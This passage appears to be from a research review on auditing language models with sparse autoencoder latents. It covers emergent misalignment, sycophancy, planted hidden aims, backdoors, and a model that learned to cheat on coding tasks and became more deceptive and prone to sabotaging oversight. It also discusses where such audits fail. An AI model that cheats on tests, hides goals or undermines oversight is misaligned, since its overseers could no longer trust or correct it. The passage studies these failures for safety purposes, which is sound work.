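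They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of responses. The top 100 latents by this score included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. One latent, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first for both models and steered most strongly towards both kinds of misbehaviour. The same latent can therefore affect behaviours that look unrelated.

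The formula also partly avoids the problems in the two calculations because it uses the component of the activation along a latent's direction, whether or not the latent is active. In the idealised example of absorption, the "starts with S" latent would still get credit on "short", where it is inactive but the activation contains the S direction. For the same reason, 50 latents with nearly the same direction would each get almost full credit instead of 2%. If the 50 directions were unrelated, each latent would still get only a small share of the credit. The score also requires examples of the bad behaviour and, because it is a linear estimate, could miss backups that matter only once other latents are removed.

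### Searching without knowing the concept

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires less prior knowledge. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts designed to elicit misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100. A person could read descriptions of all 100 latents and might become suspicious. But the researchers still needed a test for misalignment to identify which latents caused it.

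A reference atlas replaces the earlier version of the model with a panel of other models. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026), Wu and Che trained one dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct the activations of four chat models at once. To examine a fifth model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a new decoder. Researchers can then reuse the descriptions of the shared latents and any families of latents they have already assembled. Wu and Che also train a second SAE on whatever the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct in the fifth model.

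Wu and Che tested the approach by planting three aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. The second SAE's top-ranked latent matched the planted aim in all six runs. Intervening with this SAE eliminated the planted behaviour for every aim in both models and did not affect harmless control prompts. For one of the models, Wu and Che also trained an ordinary SAE and a dictionary shared between two models, and neither ranked the planted aim first.

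The result shows that a narrow aim does not have to be scattered across many latents, but the method depends on the aim being unusual. If every model in the panel had learned to seek high ratings from its graders, the shared dictionary could include that aim, and nothing would mark it as suspicious. The shared dictionary also left most of the variance to the second SAE, with an FVU of 0.59 on one new model and 0.73 on the other, so a broad aim could still be scattered across the second SAE's latents.

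A general guess about a hidden behaviour may not help much. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations. A direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect such backdoors, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but an ordinary user would not know the trigger. These experiments did not use SAE latents, but a search for latents that starts from a general idea of misbehaviour could fail in the same way.

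### How a learned goal might differ

A goal that a model acquires in ordinary training could be more scattered than any of these examples. Misaligned personas are already present before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates their persona latents, they found many stories about villains and domination, so an SAE trained on such text has plenty of examples to learn a villain latent from. A goal such as getting high scores from automated graders may not match any stock character.

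Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of correct code, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a persona the model already had. A goal that has shaped a model through months of training could be connected to far more of its processing.

Refusal also differs from a goal in having a recognisable form, which Prakash and colleagues could track through the probability of one word. A goal might appear only in a series of choices over a long task, each with an innocent explanation. In that case, no single word or answer would show which latents to look for. Refusal is therefore good evidence that dictionaries can scatter a behaviour, but it isn't good evidence of how far they would scatter a goal.

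Planted behaviours usually come from narrow fine-tuning, which makes them easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that such training biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject of the training data. Broader training may leave no such trace. An auditor would also have no otherwise identical model without the goal to compare against, and an earlier version would differ in thousands of irrelevant ways. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect that ranking latents by change in activation will turn up even fewer relevant ones after broader fine-tuning.

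In one experiment closer to ordinary training, Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona latent was also more active in this model, so a latent found through one kind of misbehaviour was a warning sign of another. But an auditor could not have concluded from the latent's higher activity that the model had learned to cheat on coding problems.
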